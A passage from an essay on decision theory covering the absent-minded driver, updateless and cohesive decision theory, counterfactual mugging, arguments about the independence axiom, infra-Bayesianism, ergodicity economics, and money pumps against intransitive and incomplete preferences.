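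They are mainly interested in what happens when the driver reaches an exit. Suppose first that he can't randomise, so he planned at the bar to continue. At an exit, he thinks he is equally likely to be at the first or the second. Leaving is then worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, which is more than the 1 he gets by continuing. He now wants to abandon his plan, even though his preferences haven't changed and he always knew he would reach an exit.

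The same thing happens with q = 2/3. He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two thirds of the time, so Piccione and Rubinstein assign a probability of 3/5 to his being at the first. If he could now choose a new q for the rest of the trip, he would choose 1/3. The only value he wouldn't want to change on the way is 4/9. That policy is worth only about 1.19 when evaluated from the bar.

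Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that the considerations at the bar and on the road differ, but that there is no paradox or inconsistency. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* also concludes that the danger of inconsistency is only apparent. Piccione and Rubinstein themselves offer a way to remove the conflict, which is for the driver to assume that he is choosing only at the present exit and will follow the original policy at the other. If that policy is q = 2/3, leaving is worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6, and continuing is worth 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6. The two are equal, so he has no reason to change course.

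They prove that the best policy always passes this test. In other problems with forgetting, though, a worse policy can pass a similar test because no single change improves it. Dai removed this weakness from updateless decision theory by having it choose whole policies.

An updateless driver calculates 4q − 3q² once and never needs to estimate where he is. This is useful because it isn't obvious how he should make that estimate. Piccione and Rubinstein find two rules reasonable. If he continues half the time, the chance that he is at the first exit is 2/3 under one rule and 3/4 under the other.

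The second rule can also lead an agent into bad bets. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent passes a certain point once or twice, and it can't tell the visits apart. Under this rule, it always assigns a 1/2 chance to being on the single-visit route, so it will accept a bet that pays $1.10 on that route and costs $1 on the other. If someone offers the bet at every visit, the agent wins $1.10 half the time and loses $2 half the time, for an average loss of $0.45. An updateless agent evaluates the policy of accepting, sees this loss, and declines.

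### Cohesive decision theory

The philosopher Christopher Meacham reached almost the same rule from a different problem. His *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) starts with a puzzle by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time within two minutes. A piece is worth its share of the apple. If Eve takes infinitely many pieces, she is thrown out of Eden, which loses her 10 units of utility.

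Taking any single piece doesn't change whether Eve takes finitely or infinitely many, so she always does better by taking the piece in front of her, whatever she does about the others. She takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, when she could have had 0 by refusing everything. Here an expected utility maximiser loses by choosing act by act, even though it forgets nothing and nobody predicts its choices. The case requires infinitely many choices.

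The three philosophers defend standard decision theory by blaming Eve's inability to bind herself. If she could commit to a finite number of pieces, the theory would permit it. Meacham objects that a problem with an option to bind oneself is a different problem, and doing well in it doesn't excuse a bad result in the original. This defense would work if no theory could avoid the bad result without binding, but Meacham gives one that can.

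In *cohesive decision theory*, the agent does what it would have wanted to bind itself to do. Let S be a strategy that covers every decision problem the agent might face, c₀ its initial degrees of belief and u₀ its initial utilities. The value of S is the sum, over every possible world w, of

c₀(w : S) × u₀(w),

where c₀(w : S) is the probability of w given that the agent follows S. This can be a causal or an evidential probability, so the theory comes in two versions. In Eden, no strategy is best, because one more piece always helps as long as the total is finite. Meacham therefore allows Eve to pick any strategy that comes close enough to the upper limit.

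Meacham points out that this agent, unlike McClennen's, needs no willpower, foresight or earlier commitment. It also responds to what it learns, because a strategy can prescribe different acts for different states of belief. Updateless agents differ from resolute agents mainly in these same ways.

The theory has a drawback that sophisticated choice avoids. Meacham describes an alcoholic who enjoys a bar's atmosphere but expects to drink if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so cohesive decision theory recommends going, while a sophisticated agent would stay home. Cohesive decision theory evaluates each strategy as if the agent will follow all of it, which is reasonable for a program that looks up each act in its best policy, but often not for a person.

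### Objections to paying

The most common objection to paying in the counterfactual mugging is that the agent knows it will lose $100 and get nothing back. Nesov makes this point when setting out the problem. The policy of paying had an expected value of $4,950 before the toss, but the agent now knows how the coin landed. LessWrong's entry on the problem notes that even the forum's slogan, "rationalists should win", can count against paying.

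Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar objection to a related theory in *On Functional Decision Theory*. A predictor puts $1M in the first of two transparent boxes if it predicts that the agent will take only that box, and it always puts $1,000 in the second. Agents that take only the first box nearly always leave with $1M, while agents that take both nearly always leave with $1,000. But whatever an agent sees in the boxes, it gets $1,000 more by taking both. Schwarz concludes that taking both is rational, even though agents that do so end up poorer. On this view, it can be good to be a certain type of agent even if it isn't rational to act as that type does. Meacham also considers taking only the first box here a counterintuitive result of the evidential version of cohesive decision theory.

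Defenders of paying try to weaken the intuition behind the objection. One reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* offered an everyday version. A company has two $100 lottery tickets left, one of which must win the $10,000 prize. You are out, so your neighbour buys one for you, and it loses. Many people would feel they owed him the $100. Other readers replied that you have a friendship with your neighbour to protect. He would also presumably have given you the prize without first working out whether you would have repaid him for a losing ticket.

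A symmetrical version of the mugging is a stronger example. Suppose Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid on the other side. An agent that always refuses gets nothing, and one that always pays gets $9,900 for certain. An agent that ignores the branch it isn't on misses this sure gain. An opponent can answer that an agent that knows it will act the same way on both sides has an ordinary reason to pay, since its payment shows that it would have paid on the other side. That reason doesn't apply to Nesov's version, where the agent gets nothing after it pays.

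Meacham considers a more general form of the objection: why should an agent do what seems reasonable by its initial beliefs instead of its current ones? If "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by current beliefs, the objection assumes what it is supposed to prove. If it means following cohesive decision theory, the agent is already doing what is reasonable by its current beliefs. Meacham thinks we should judge the theory by whether it gives the right answers across many cases. That is a fair test, but people who find paying absurd will count the mugging as one of the wrong answers. Both sides agree on the value of each policy but disagree about whether that value matters to an agent that has already seen tails, which is again the dispute over separability.

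### Which prior?

The other main objection, raised in *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, concerns where the two probabilities of one half in the calculation come from. By the time the agent hears of the game, the coin has landed. The probability is one half for someone who knows the rules but not the result, and the agent was never in that position. If it goes back to what it believed before it had heard of Omega, it has to consider everything else it might have met instead.

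A reader of Nesov's post showed how this could change the answer. Suppose another predictor, No-mega, gives $10,000 to agents that would have refused to pay Omega. If the agent meets No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so refusing is better when p is above about 33 per cent.

Other readers replied that Omega is far more likely than a second predictor that exists only to reward people for refusing Omega. That sounds right once Omega has appeared and explained itself, but an updateless agent can use that observation only to select an act, not to revise its prior. The reply therefore works only if the agent's prior already makes Omega more likely than the second predictor.

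Meacham considers three candidates for the initial beliefs. They could be the first beliefs the agent ever had, but giving these special authority seems arbitrary. They could be the beliefs the agent ought to have with no evidence, which Meacham finds more attractive. Or they could be the initial beliefs of an ideal subject in the agent's situation. Philosophers disagree about whether only one set of beliefs is rational without evidence. If more than one is, two updateless agents with the same goals and evidence can rationally act differently for the rest of their lives.

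*UDT1.01* raises a practical version of the problem. An ordinary learner learns about its environment as it acts, but an updateless agent needs a prior that already covers how every predictor would respond to every policy, and theorists rarely explain where this information comes from. The agent must also compare a huge number of policies. With two possible observations and two possible acts at each of ten steps, it may have to act after any of 1,023 histories, which gives about 10³⁰⁸ policies. It may also know too little at the start to choose a policy well. The post concludes that progress requires restricting the theory to environments with enough structure for an agent to learn.

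An agent could choose its policy from the prior without ranking policies by expected utility, and it would still face these difficulties.

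## The argument that updateless agents need not maximise expected utility

An agent that follows updateless decision theory uses its prior to choose a whole policy, and ranks the policies by expected utility. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant thinks that choosing policies by the prior undermines the usual reasons for ranking them by expected utility. In a 2022 comment, quoted at length in *On The Independence Axiom*, he wrote that "the concept of expected utility maximization is a mistake".

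### Garrabrant's argument

He reasons in three steps:

1. Every argument he knows for expected utility assumes that when an agent observes something, it stops caring about the possible worlds where the observation went differently.
2. A reflectively stable agent doesn't stop caring about those worlds.
3. So none of these arguments gives a reflectively stable agent a reason to maximise expected utility.

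The first step holds for Hammond's theorem and Gustafsson's money pump, which both rely on separability. In the staged tree, the agent prefers A at the node only because it leaves the 1/3 chance of getting nothing out of its evaluation. An agent that keeps including that chance does not come to prefer A, so the pump doesn't work on it.

An agent is reflectively stable if it wouldn't change its way of making decisions when given the chance. An expected utility maximiser that updates on its observations isn't stable if it expects to play Omega's coin game, because before the toss it would rewrite itself to pay on tails. An updateless agent would pay without this change, so it has no reason to make it.

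Garrabrant concludes that an updateless agent could start from any complete and transitive ranking of lotteries. Each policy yields a lottery under the prior, and the agent follows the policy whose lottery it ranks highest. It could rank them by risk-weighted utility instead of expected utility. The agent in the running example would then take B at the node, as a resolute agent does, even if it had never made a plan.

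### One prior and one choice

Another participant in the discussion pointed out that, with a fixed prior, many of an agent's preferences between lotteries never affect its choices. Suppose the staged tree is the only problem the agent will ever face. Its prior gives it a 2/3 chance of reaching the node, so it chooses only between A′ and B′, and never between A and B, where it would show the other half of its violation. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would also pick B′, so the two agents would behave identically. Schwarz makes a related point that agents with no preferences between most lotteries technically violate the axioms, but the violation need not lead them to make a choice that harms them.

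Nesov argued that an agent that chooses one policy for everything makes only one choice, so there is no other choice for it to be consistent with. We can ask what the agent would have picked if someone had removed most of the policies just before it chose, but nobody removes them, and the question assumes that the agent would update on their removal.

Benja Fallenstein addressed this worry in a 2012 post, *why you must maximize expected utility*. She imagines an AI that chooses once among giant lookup tables, each of which specifies an act for every possible situation. The AI's builder can't foresee exactly which tables will be available, so they have to give it a formula that works for any set of tables. This is a good reason to want a ranking that doesn't depend on which tables are available, but it doesn't support the independence axiom in particular, because risk-weighted utility also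 gives such a ranking.

Fallenstein defends independence separately. Omega offers a bet on a fair coin that pays $10,000 for correctly calling heads but only $100 for correctly calling tails. There is a 3 per cent chance that Omega has been called away and the game is off. If the game is on, heads is the better bet, and if it is off, the choice makes no difference, so heads must be better overall. She compares this to the rule that if one result of an experiment would make a hypothesis more likely and the other would leave its probability unchanged, you should already consider the hypothesis more likely than you do.

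This argument evaluates the bet in each case separately and then combines the verdicts, which is the method that an agent violating independence rejects. In the staged tree, such an agent considers A better if it reaches the node, and the choice makes no difference if it doesn't, yet it plans to take B. So although Fallenstein's AI chooses among whole tables, her argument for the axiom uses the assumption that Garrabrant identifies.

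Nesov didn't conclude that expected utility is wrong. He thinks any decision theory needs an account of how an agent's decisions fit together, and that pure updatelessness doesn't provide one. In his view, expected utility and updatelessness are both incomplete, so neither can refute the other.

### Alice and Bob

Garrabrant's example of a reasonable violation is a married couple deciding where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta, while Bob prefers Boston and feels more strongly about it. Bob also has an 80 per cent chance of a job offer in California, which he would like much more than either city and Alice would like about as much as Boston. They will go to California if the offer comes, but they have to decide where to go if it doesn't.

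Garrabrant gives no utilities, but the following numbers fit his description. Suppose that the couple ranks lotteries by multiplying Alice's expected utility by Bob's.

| Prospect | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Boston | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| California | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 2.4 | 8.2 | 19.68 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 2 | 8.6 | 17.2 |

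When the couple chooses only between the two cities, Boston scores higher than Atlanta, by 6 to 4. When the city is a fallback in a policy with an 80 per cent chance of California, Atlanta scores higher, by 19.68 to 17.2. The chance of California is the same in both policies, so the couple's reversal violates independence.

The preference switches because the product of Bob's and Alice's expected utilities depends on proportional changes in each. In the straight choice, going to Boston instead of Atlanta triples Bob's utility and halves Alice's. As a fallback, Boston raises Bob's expected utility by only 5 per cent, because his prospects are already excellent, and lowers Alice's by 17 per cent. With these numbers, Atlanta, which favours Alice, is the better fallback whenever the chance of California is above 1/9.

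Adding the utilities with fixed weights can't produce this pattern. If Alice's utility counts w times as much as Bob's, Boston is worth 2w + 3 and Atlanta 4w + 1, so Boston is better whenever w is below 1, whatever the chance of California. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if a group and its members all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the group respects its members' unanimous preferences, it must rank lotteries by a weighted sum of their utilities. A couple that wants to balance its members' prospects in this way therefore has to give up independence, unless it counts fairness as part of the outcomes.

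Garrabrant calls such preferences *geometrically rational*, because ranking by the product is the same as ranking by the geometric mean. An agent with these preferences can prefer a lottery to each of its prizes. A 1/4 chance of Atlanta and a 3/4 chance of Boston gives Alice and Bob 2.5 each, and the product, 6.25, is higher than the product for either city. The risk-weighted agent in the running example never prefers a mixture to both of its parts, because its risk function curves upward.

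Suppose the couple choose the policy with Atlanta as the fallback, and the job offer falls through. A trader then tries to exploit them by offering to let them go to Boston instead for a penny. They refuse, because they still compare whole policies, and the one with Atlanta is still better. If they compared only the two cities, they would accept and pay to abandon a policy they had just chosen. They also have no reason to pay in advance to block the trader's offer, as a sophisticated agent might. Garrabrant adds that they could behave this way even if they first discussed Atlanta and Boston after the job offer fell through, by working out what they would have chosen beforehand and doing that.

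One reader objected that the couple could do better with an insurance contract, under which Bob compensates Alice if they end up in Boston. Garrabrant agreed that they should maximise a sum if they could transfer utility freely at a fixed rate, but he assumes that no efficient compensation is possible for such a big decision. Another objection was that a couple's rule for settling disagreements isn't a preference. Garrabrant thinks an individual can reasonably treat their own conflicting preferences in the same way, though someone who doesn't regard their desires as parties to a bargain will find the example less persuasive.

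### Ranking policies by the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism offers another updateless rule that doesn't maximise expected utility. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy, 2020) presents it for agents that can't describe their environment exactly. A standard Bayesian agent is only guaranteed to learn well if one of its hypotheses is true, but the real world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can specify just some properties of the environment, such as that every second digit in a sequence is 0. It then covers every probability distribution with those properties.

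The agent assigns no probabilities to the distributions within a hypothesis. Economists call this *Knightian uncertainty*. The agent ranks policies by their lowest expected utility under any of these distributions. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview, Kosoy compares this to imagining an adversary who picks the distribution.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent can also give ordinary probabilities to whole hypotheses and average their worst cases, so it doesn't expect disaster everywhere. If every hypothesis contains a single distribution, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian.

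Hanany and Klibanoff's agents, which also go by the lowest expected utility, have to discard some distributions after an observation to keep to their plans. Infra-Bayesian agents instead keep track of the utility that each distribution assigns to branches that are no longer possible. Diffractor and Vanessa illustrate this with a fair coin. The agent sees how it lands and says "heads" or "tails". It knows that it is in one of two environments:

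- COPY pays 1 if the agent says what the coin shows, and 0 otherwise.
- REVERSE HEADS pays 0.5 on tails whatever the agent says. On heads, it pays 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

| Policy | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say what the coin shows | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say the opposite | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

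The best policy is always to say "tails". Now suppose the coin lands heads. If the agent forgets the other branch, either answer pays 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so it has no reason to prefer "tails". To avoid this, the agent evaluates each answer in each environment by

λ × (expected utility on the remaining branch) + b,

where λ is the prior probability of that branch and b is the expected utility from the branches that the observation excludes. Here λ is 1/2. Since the agent would have said "tails" on tails, b is 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "heads" is now worth 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, and saying "tails" is worth 0.5 and 0.75. The worst cases are 0.25 and 0.5, so the agent says "tails", as it planned. It then rescales the values, which doesn't change the ranking.

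The example also shows how the rule violates independence. Suppose the agent had mistakenly committed itself to saying "heads" on tails. Its best answer on heads would then be "heads", with a worst case of 0.25 instead of 0. Its preference on heads reverses even though its options there are the same as before, and the only change is to what happens on tails, which doesn't depend on the option it takes on heads.

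However, this violation differs from the one in the running example. The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler gave axioms for worst-case expected utility in 1989, and their version of independence applies only when the common part has the same value in every state of the world. In the coin example, its value depends on the environment. When all the probabilities are known, as they are for A, B, A′ and B′, the agent maximises expected utility, so it would never prefer both A to B and B′ to A′. Infra-Bayesianism departs from independence only where the agent lacks probabilities, whereas the original axiom concerns lotteries with known probabilities.

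The rule can also handle predictors. In what Diffractor and Vanessa call the *Nirvana trick*, each possible prediction gets its own environment, and an agent that proves the prediction wrong receives an infinite reward. The imagined adversary avoids this by always picking an environment where the prediction is right. In the counterfactual mugging, an agent that pays faces the environment where Omega predicts payment, which is worth $4,950, while an agent that refuses faces the one where Omega predicts refusal, which is worth nothing. The agent therefore pays, as in updateless decision theory.

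Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, for simple problems with a finite number of outcomes. In a test with Knightian uncertainty, its worst-case shortfall from the best policy (its regret) was lower than that of standard learning agents. It also chose the best policy in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor fills an opaque box only if it expects the agent to leave a second box behind. These results show that an agent can use the rule in practice, but not that it should care so much about the worst case.

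### Whether the argument gives a reason to violate independence

An updateless agent that maximises expected utility is just as reflectively stable as the couple. It pays Omega, never regrets its policy and, as a reader of *On The Independence Axiom* pointed out, still obeys independence when it chooses that policy. Garrabrant's argument therefore removes a reason to obey independence without giving an agent any reason to violate it.

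The reasons for violating independence have to come from something other than updatelessness. The couple wants to treat both partners fairly, the infra-Bayesian agent lacks probabilities, and Buchak's agents give extra weight to what they are sure to get. Someone who accepts none of these reasons can be updateless and still satisfy independence. Garrabrant likewise says only that he sees no good argument that updateless agents should satisfy independence, not that they must violate it.

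Reflective stability even counts slightly in favour of independence. In an ordinary decision tree, an expected utility maximiser is stable whether or not it updates, because its best plan always matches its later choices. A risk-weighted agent that updates isn't stable even there, since at the start of the staged tree it would rewrite itself to take B at the node. Independence therefore makes it easier to be stable, though this doesn't matter for an agent that is already updateless.

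Some arguments for independence don't involve observations. One reader of the essay proposed that the axiom only requires an agent to reduce compound lotteries. The agent in the running example reduces them and still violates independence, so the proposal is wrong. If it were right, it would be an exception to Garrabrant's first step.

Dai also regards the question as open. In a 2026 comment on the essay, he recalled that his original proposal used expected utility for uncertainty about mathematical facts only as a "temporary placeholder". As far as he knew, nobody had yet found the right replacement.

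### Ergodicity economics

*On The Independence Axiom* argues for a stronger conclusion than Garrabrant's. It claims that updatelessness and *ergodicity economics*, a programme led by the physicist Ole Peters, separately lead to rejecting the independence axiom. In ergodicity economics, an agent evaluates a gamble by how fast its wealth would grow over a long time, instead of averaging over possible results.

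The two can differ sharply. For example, a bet with an even chance of gaining 50 per cent of one's wealth or losing 40 per cent raises average wealth by 5 per cent a round. But a gain and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so someone who keeps playing will almost certainly lose about 5 per cent a round in the long run.

*The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) shows that when gains and losses multiply wealth, as in this gamble, the agent acts like an expected utility maximiser whose utility is the logarithm of wealth. When they add or subtract fixed amounts, it acts as if its utility were proportional to wealth. The essay's author concludes that the agent violates independence, since its preference between two gambles can depend on whether its other prospects multiply its wealth or add to it.

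A critic replied that the agent may just have a fixed utility function, the logarithm of final wealth. Such an agent satisfies independence but bets differently when the process changes, because the same bet then leads to different final wealth. When gains add, small bets hardly change the slope of the logarithm, so the agent treats them almost as if its utility were proportional to wealth.

The author answered that the two agents differ over large additive bets. Suppose an agent with $100 can take an even chance of gaining $60 or losing $50. The bet gains $5 on average, so the ergodicity agent accepts it, but the logarithmic agent refuses. The critic responded that taking such large risks can ruin an agent, so it is a poor way to grow wealth. The essay therefore lacks a clear case where violating independence serves the agent's stated aim.

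The author also said that the agent cares about both the process and the distribution of final wealth. If so, it can value two plans differently even when they give the same lottery over final wealth. But the axioms apply to a ranking of lotteries, and this agent doesn't have one unless the outcomes include the process. Such an agent behaves more like agents that reject reduction than like the risk-weighted agent.

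Another reader questioned the claim that ergodicity economics is a form of resolute choice. Following a plan that covers the whole future doesn't make an agent resolute, because expected utility maximisers do that too. To support the claim, the author would need a case where the agent keeps to its plan even though it would choose differently if it evaluated its options afresh, and the essay doesn't contain one.

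The essay's defence of preferring known chances to unknown ones has a mathematical problem. Its author says that the long-run growth rate is a concave function of the chance p of winning, so uncertainty about p lowers average growth. If the agent stakes a fixed fraction f of its wealth at even odds, the rate is

p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

This is linear in p, so uncertainty about p doesn't change the average. Knowing p would help the agent choose a better f, but an expected utility maximiser with logarithmic utility values that information too.

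The essay makes a stronger case for limiting a 2009 argument by Stuart Armstrong. Armstrong reasoned that even an agent that doesn't satisfy the independence axiom should act much like an expected utility maximiser if it faces many independent gambles, as in the repeated choice between A and B. The essay points out that this holds only if the gambles' results are added together. When they multiply, the growth rate stabilises, so the argument doesn't favour maximising average wealth.

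In a later comment, the author separated two questions that the essay had conflated. The first is how to rank lotteries, on which expected utility theorists disagree with Buchak and Peters. The second is which lottery each act leads to, on which causal, evidential and updateless decision theorists disagree. He said an agent could combine any answer to the first with any answer to the second. This undercuts the essay's claim that updatelessness and ergodicity economics converge, because an agent could then accept everything updateless theorists say about Omega and still rank its policies by expected utility.

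## What happens to completeness, transitivity and continuity

An agent that keeps to its plans avoids the money pump for independence. Gustafsson's pumps for transitivity and completeness also depend on separability, so keeping to a plan blocks them too, though with a different drawback in each case. His argument for continuity doesn't depend on separability. Below, A, B and C stand for any options, not the lotteries of the running example. A⁻ is A minus a small fee, and A⁻⁻ is A minus a larger one.

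### A money pump for cyclic preferences

The coffee drinker prefers one lump of sugar (A) to two (B), two to three (C), and three to one. Suppose she has A, and a trader offers her C for A, then B for C, then A⁻ (A minus a small payment) for B. If she considers each trade on its own, she accepts all three and ends up having paid for the cup she started with. In this case, she can avoid the loss by looking ahead. She can tell that she would accept the last trade, so accepting the second would leave her with A⁻, which she likes less than C. She therefore stops after the first trade.

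The Upfront Money Pump, which Gustafsson and Rabinowicz designed, works against an agent with foresight. At each numbered node, the upper branch accepts a trade and the lower branch refuses it:

```
1 ─┬─ A⁻
   └─ 2 ─┬─ B
         └─ 3 ─┬─ C
               └─ A
```

At node 3, she would swap A for C. Node 2 is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. At node 1, she therefore chooses between A⁻ and B. She prefers A⁻ if the fee is small, so she pays, although she could have kept A by refusing every trade. Gustafsson shows that a longer version of the tree can make her pay over $1 million if her preferences between the cups don't change with her wealth.

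A resolute coffee drinker refuses every trade and keeps A, so the pump no longer gives her a reason to have transitive preferences. But her position is weaker than that of the resolute agent in the staged tree. That agent acts against its preference at the node because it ranked the other option higher at the start. The coffee drinker prefers C to A at node 3, and at the start she also preferred the plan that ends with C to the plan that ends with A. So she can't defend keeping A by appealing to a preference between whole plans, which is how Machina would defend the agent in the staged tree.

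Some violations of transitivity aren't cycles. Suppose another coffee drinker cares about sugar only for its taste. She is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but prefers three to one. Gustafsson turns such preferences into a cycle by adding small fees. She prefers two lumps less one cent to three lumps less two cents, because they taste the same and she saves a cent. She prefers three lumps less two cents to one lump, because she can taste the difference. And she prefers one lump to two lumps less one cent, again to save a cent.

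### Choosing a plan from a cycle

Under McClennen's procedure, a resolute agent ranks the plans and adopts the best one. In the Upfront Money Pump, the plans lead to A⁻, A, B and C, and for each of these outcomes, the first coffee drinker prefers one of the others. She therefore has no best plan and needs another way to choose.

Gustafsson discusses the *uncovered-choice rule*, which rejects an option only if some other option beats both that option and everything that option beats. The rule rejects A⁻ because A beats both A⁻ and B, the only option that A⁻ beats. It allows A, B and C. A resolute agent can pick any of these, keep to it and never pay a fee, but it will prefer one of the others to whichever it picks.

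In 1982, Peter Fishburn proposed a theory that assigns a number φ(p, q) to each pair of lotteries p and q. The number is positive if the agent prefers p to q, and φ(q, p) = −φ(p, q). To compare two lotteries, the agent averages φ over every pairing of a prize from one with a prize from the other. *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation* (2015) explains that the theory requires neither transitivity nor independence, and that the best choice may have to be a lottery, such as letting a die roll decide. Brandl and Brandt's *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) notes that the minimax theorem from game theory guarantees that there is a lottery to which the agent prefers no other.

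Suppose each preference in the cycle has a strength of 1, and the die gives each cup an equal chance. Compared with A, the die scores

⅓ × 0 + ⅓ × (−1) + ⅓ × 1 = 0.

The same holds for B and C, so the coffee drinker doesn't prefer any cup to the die. If the fee makes A⁻ worse than A by 0.01 in every comparison, she prefers the die to A⁻ by 0.01 and doesn't pay. She still has to be resolute, because if the die gives her A, she will want to swap it for C.

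She also violates independence. Comparing ApC with BpC by this method gives p(3p − 2), which is negative whenever p is below 2/3. For those values of p, she prefers BpC to ApC even though she prefers A to B. With these numbers, she can fit the cycle into a policy-level evaluation only by giving up two axioms.

### A policy-level argument for transitivity

Policy-level evaluation also supports transitivity more directly. Gustafsson uses gambles like the following to extend his money pump, but with equally likely events, we can argue without a pump:

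| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy G | A | B | C |
| Policy H | B | C | A |

In every event, G gives the coffee drinker a cup she prefers to the one H gives her. If she accepts that a policy with a better outcome in every event is better, she must prefer G to H. But both policies give each cup with probability 1/3, so if she ranks policies by their lotteries, she must be indifferent between them. She therefore can't accept that principle and also rank policies by their lotteries.

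The argument involves a single choice, so resoluteness doesn't help. It also applies to the drinker who cares only about taste, if A is three lumps, B is one and C is two. G is then better in the first event and just as good in the other two. An agent that can rank all outcomes, respects this kind of dominance and judges policies by their lotteries must therefore have transitive preferences between outcomes. The conclusion doesn't follow in Fishburn's theory, which ranks G and H equally and so violates dominance.

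The argument is less persuasive when A, B and C are lotteries. Dominance then requires the agent to judge each event separately. The risk-weighted agent does not do this in the staged tree, even though its preferences are transitive.

### Options the agent cannot rank

Completeness rules out gaps, where an agent neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. We can tell a gap from indifference by adding a small fee to one option. If an agent is indifferent between two paintings, A and B, it will prefer B once A comes with a fee. If it can't rank A and B, it may still be unable to rank them after the fee is added.

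Suppose it owns A, and a trader offers to swap A for B and then B for A⁻. Neither trade goes against its preferences, so it might accept both and pay for its own painting. But it might also stop at B, in which case the trader has only exchanged one painting for another. Gustafsson thinks a careful agent would refuse the first trade, since this trade could leave it with something worse than A and can't get it anything better. His Precaution Money Pump exploits that caution:

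```
1 ─┬─ A⁻
   └─ 2 ─┬─ A⁻⁻
         └─ 3 ─┬─ B
               └─ 4 ─┬─ B⁻
                     └─ A
```

1. At node 4, the agent can't rank B⁻ and A, so it might take either.
2. At node 3, refusing B could leave it with B⁻ and can't get it anything better than B, so it takes B.
3. At node 2, it can't rank A⁻⁻ and B, so it might take either.
4. At node 1, refusing A⁻ could leave it with A⁻⁻ and can't get it anything better than A⁻. So it pays, although it could have kept A.

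A resolute agent compares the five results at the start, picks A or B, and keeps to its plan. Unlike the coffee drinker, it has unbeaten plans to pick from. It also never has to act against a preference, whereas the risk-weighted agent must do so to carry out its best plan.

The agent doesn't need a plan if it never chooses an option worse than one it has already passed up. If it refuses A⁻ at node 1, this rule excludes A⁻⁻ at node 2. If it refuses B at node 3, the rule excludes B⁻ at node 4. The agent therefore ends up with A or B and no longer has a reason to pay at node 1.

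The rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if the agent looks ahead and its strict preferences are transitive. Suppose the rule excludes A⁻ because the agent has passed up A, and the only other option is worse than A⁻. By transitivity, that option is also worse than A, so an agent that looks ahead would have taken A instead of going to a node where both options are worse.

The rule makes past choices matter. Suppose two agents hold B, and a trader offers each one A⁻ in exchange. The agent that gave up A must refuse, while the one that never had A may accept. This violates separability if rationality requires the rule, but not if the rule is only a habit, because separability allows the agent to choose either painting and the agent can always keep B.

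Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in accepting A⁻ once A is gone, so he rejects the requirement, as he does the conservative approach to resolute choice. He also thinks the agent should refuse the first trade even if it is certain it would keep B. If it made both trades, it would have done something irrational. By separability, the second trade can't be the mistake, so the first must be. Whether the first trade is a mistake can't depend on what the agent does later.

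This means an agent can be irrational for swapping A for B even if it always follows the rule, knows that it will, and never loses anything. Someone who rejects separability can avoid this conclusion by saying that the second trade would be the mistake.

### Petersen's result

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves that agents with gaps in their preferences can avoid sure losses in general. Petersen calls an agent *invulnerable* if its preferences never force or even permit it to accept a sure loss, and never permit it to miss a sure gain.

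The preferences must satisfy *Suzumura consistency*. If a chain of options leads from X to Z, with each at least as good as the next, the agent can't prefer Z to X. This condition excludes the coffee drinkers' preferences but allows the agent to leave some pairs of options unranked. In *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, Bradley (2015) proposes a choice rule to go with it, called *strong maximality*. The agent discards every option that is worse than another, and then every option that it ranks equal to a discarded one. Suppose it prefers C to B, is indifferent between A and B, and can't rank A and C. It discards B, then A, and chooses C.

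Bradley proves that the rule always leaves at least one option if and only if the preferences are Suzumura consistent. Suzumura consistency is equivalent to transitivity when preferences are complete, so an agent that chooses plans by this rule needs transitivity only in that case.

Petersen adds a condition for choices in sequence. From the plans that strong maximality allows at a node, the agent discards any that another plan beat at an earlier node. In the painting example, this excludes A⁻ after the agent has given up A. Petersen then considers three kinds of agent:

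- *Naive agents* end up only with results that were acceptable at the start. The proof covers choices under certainty, and under uncertainty if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.
- *Sophisticated agents* can still accept a loss if they use strong maximality alone. With the added condition they avoid this, even if the probabilities depend on their later plans.
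- *Resolute agents* need no separate proof, because they never carry out a plan that was worse than another at the start.

For choices under uncertainty, the agent's preferences come from a set of utility functions. It prefers one lottery to another only if no function in the set gives the second lottery a higher expected utility. Such preferences satisfy independence, so the theorems don't show that an agent can safely combine preferential gaps with the risk-weighted agent's preferences.

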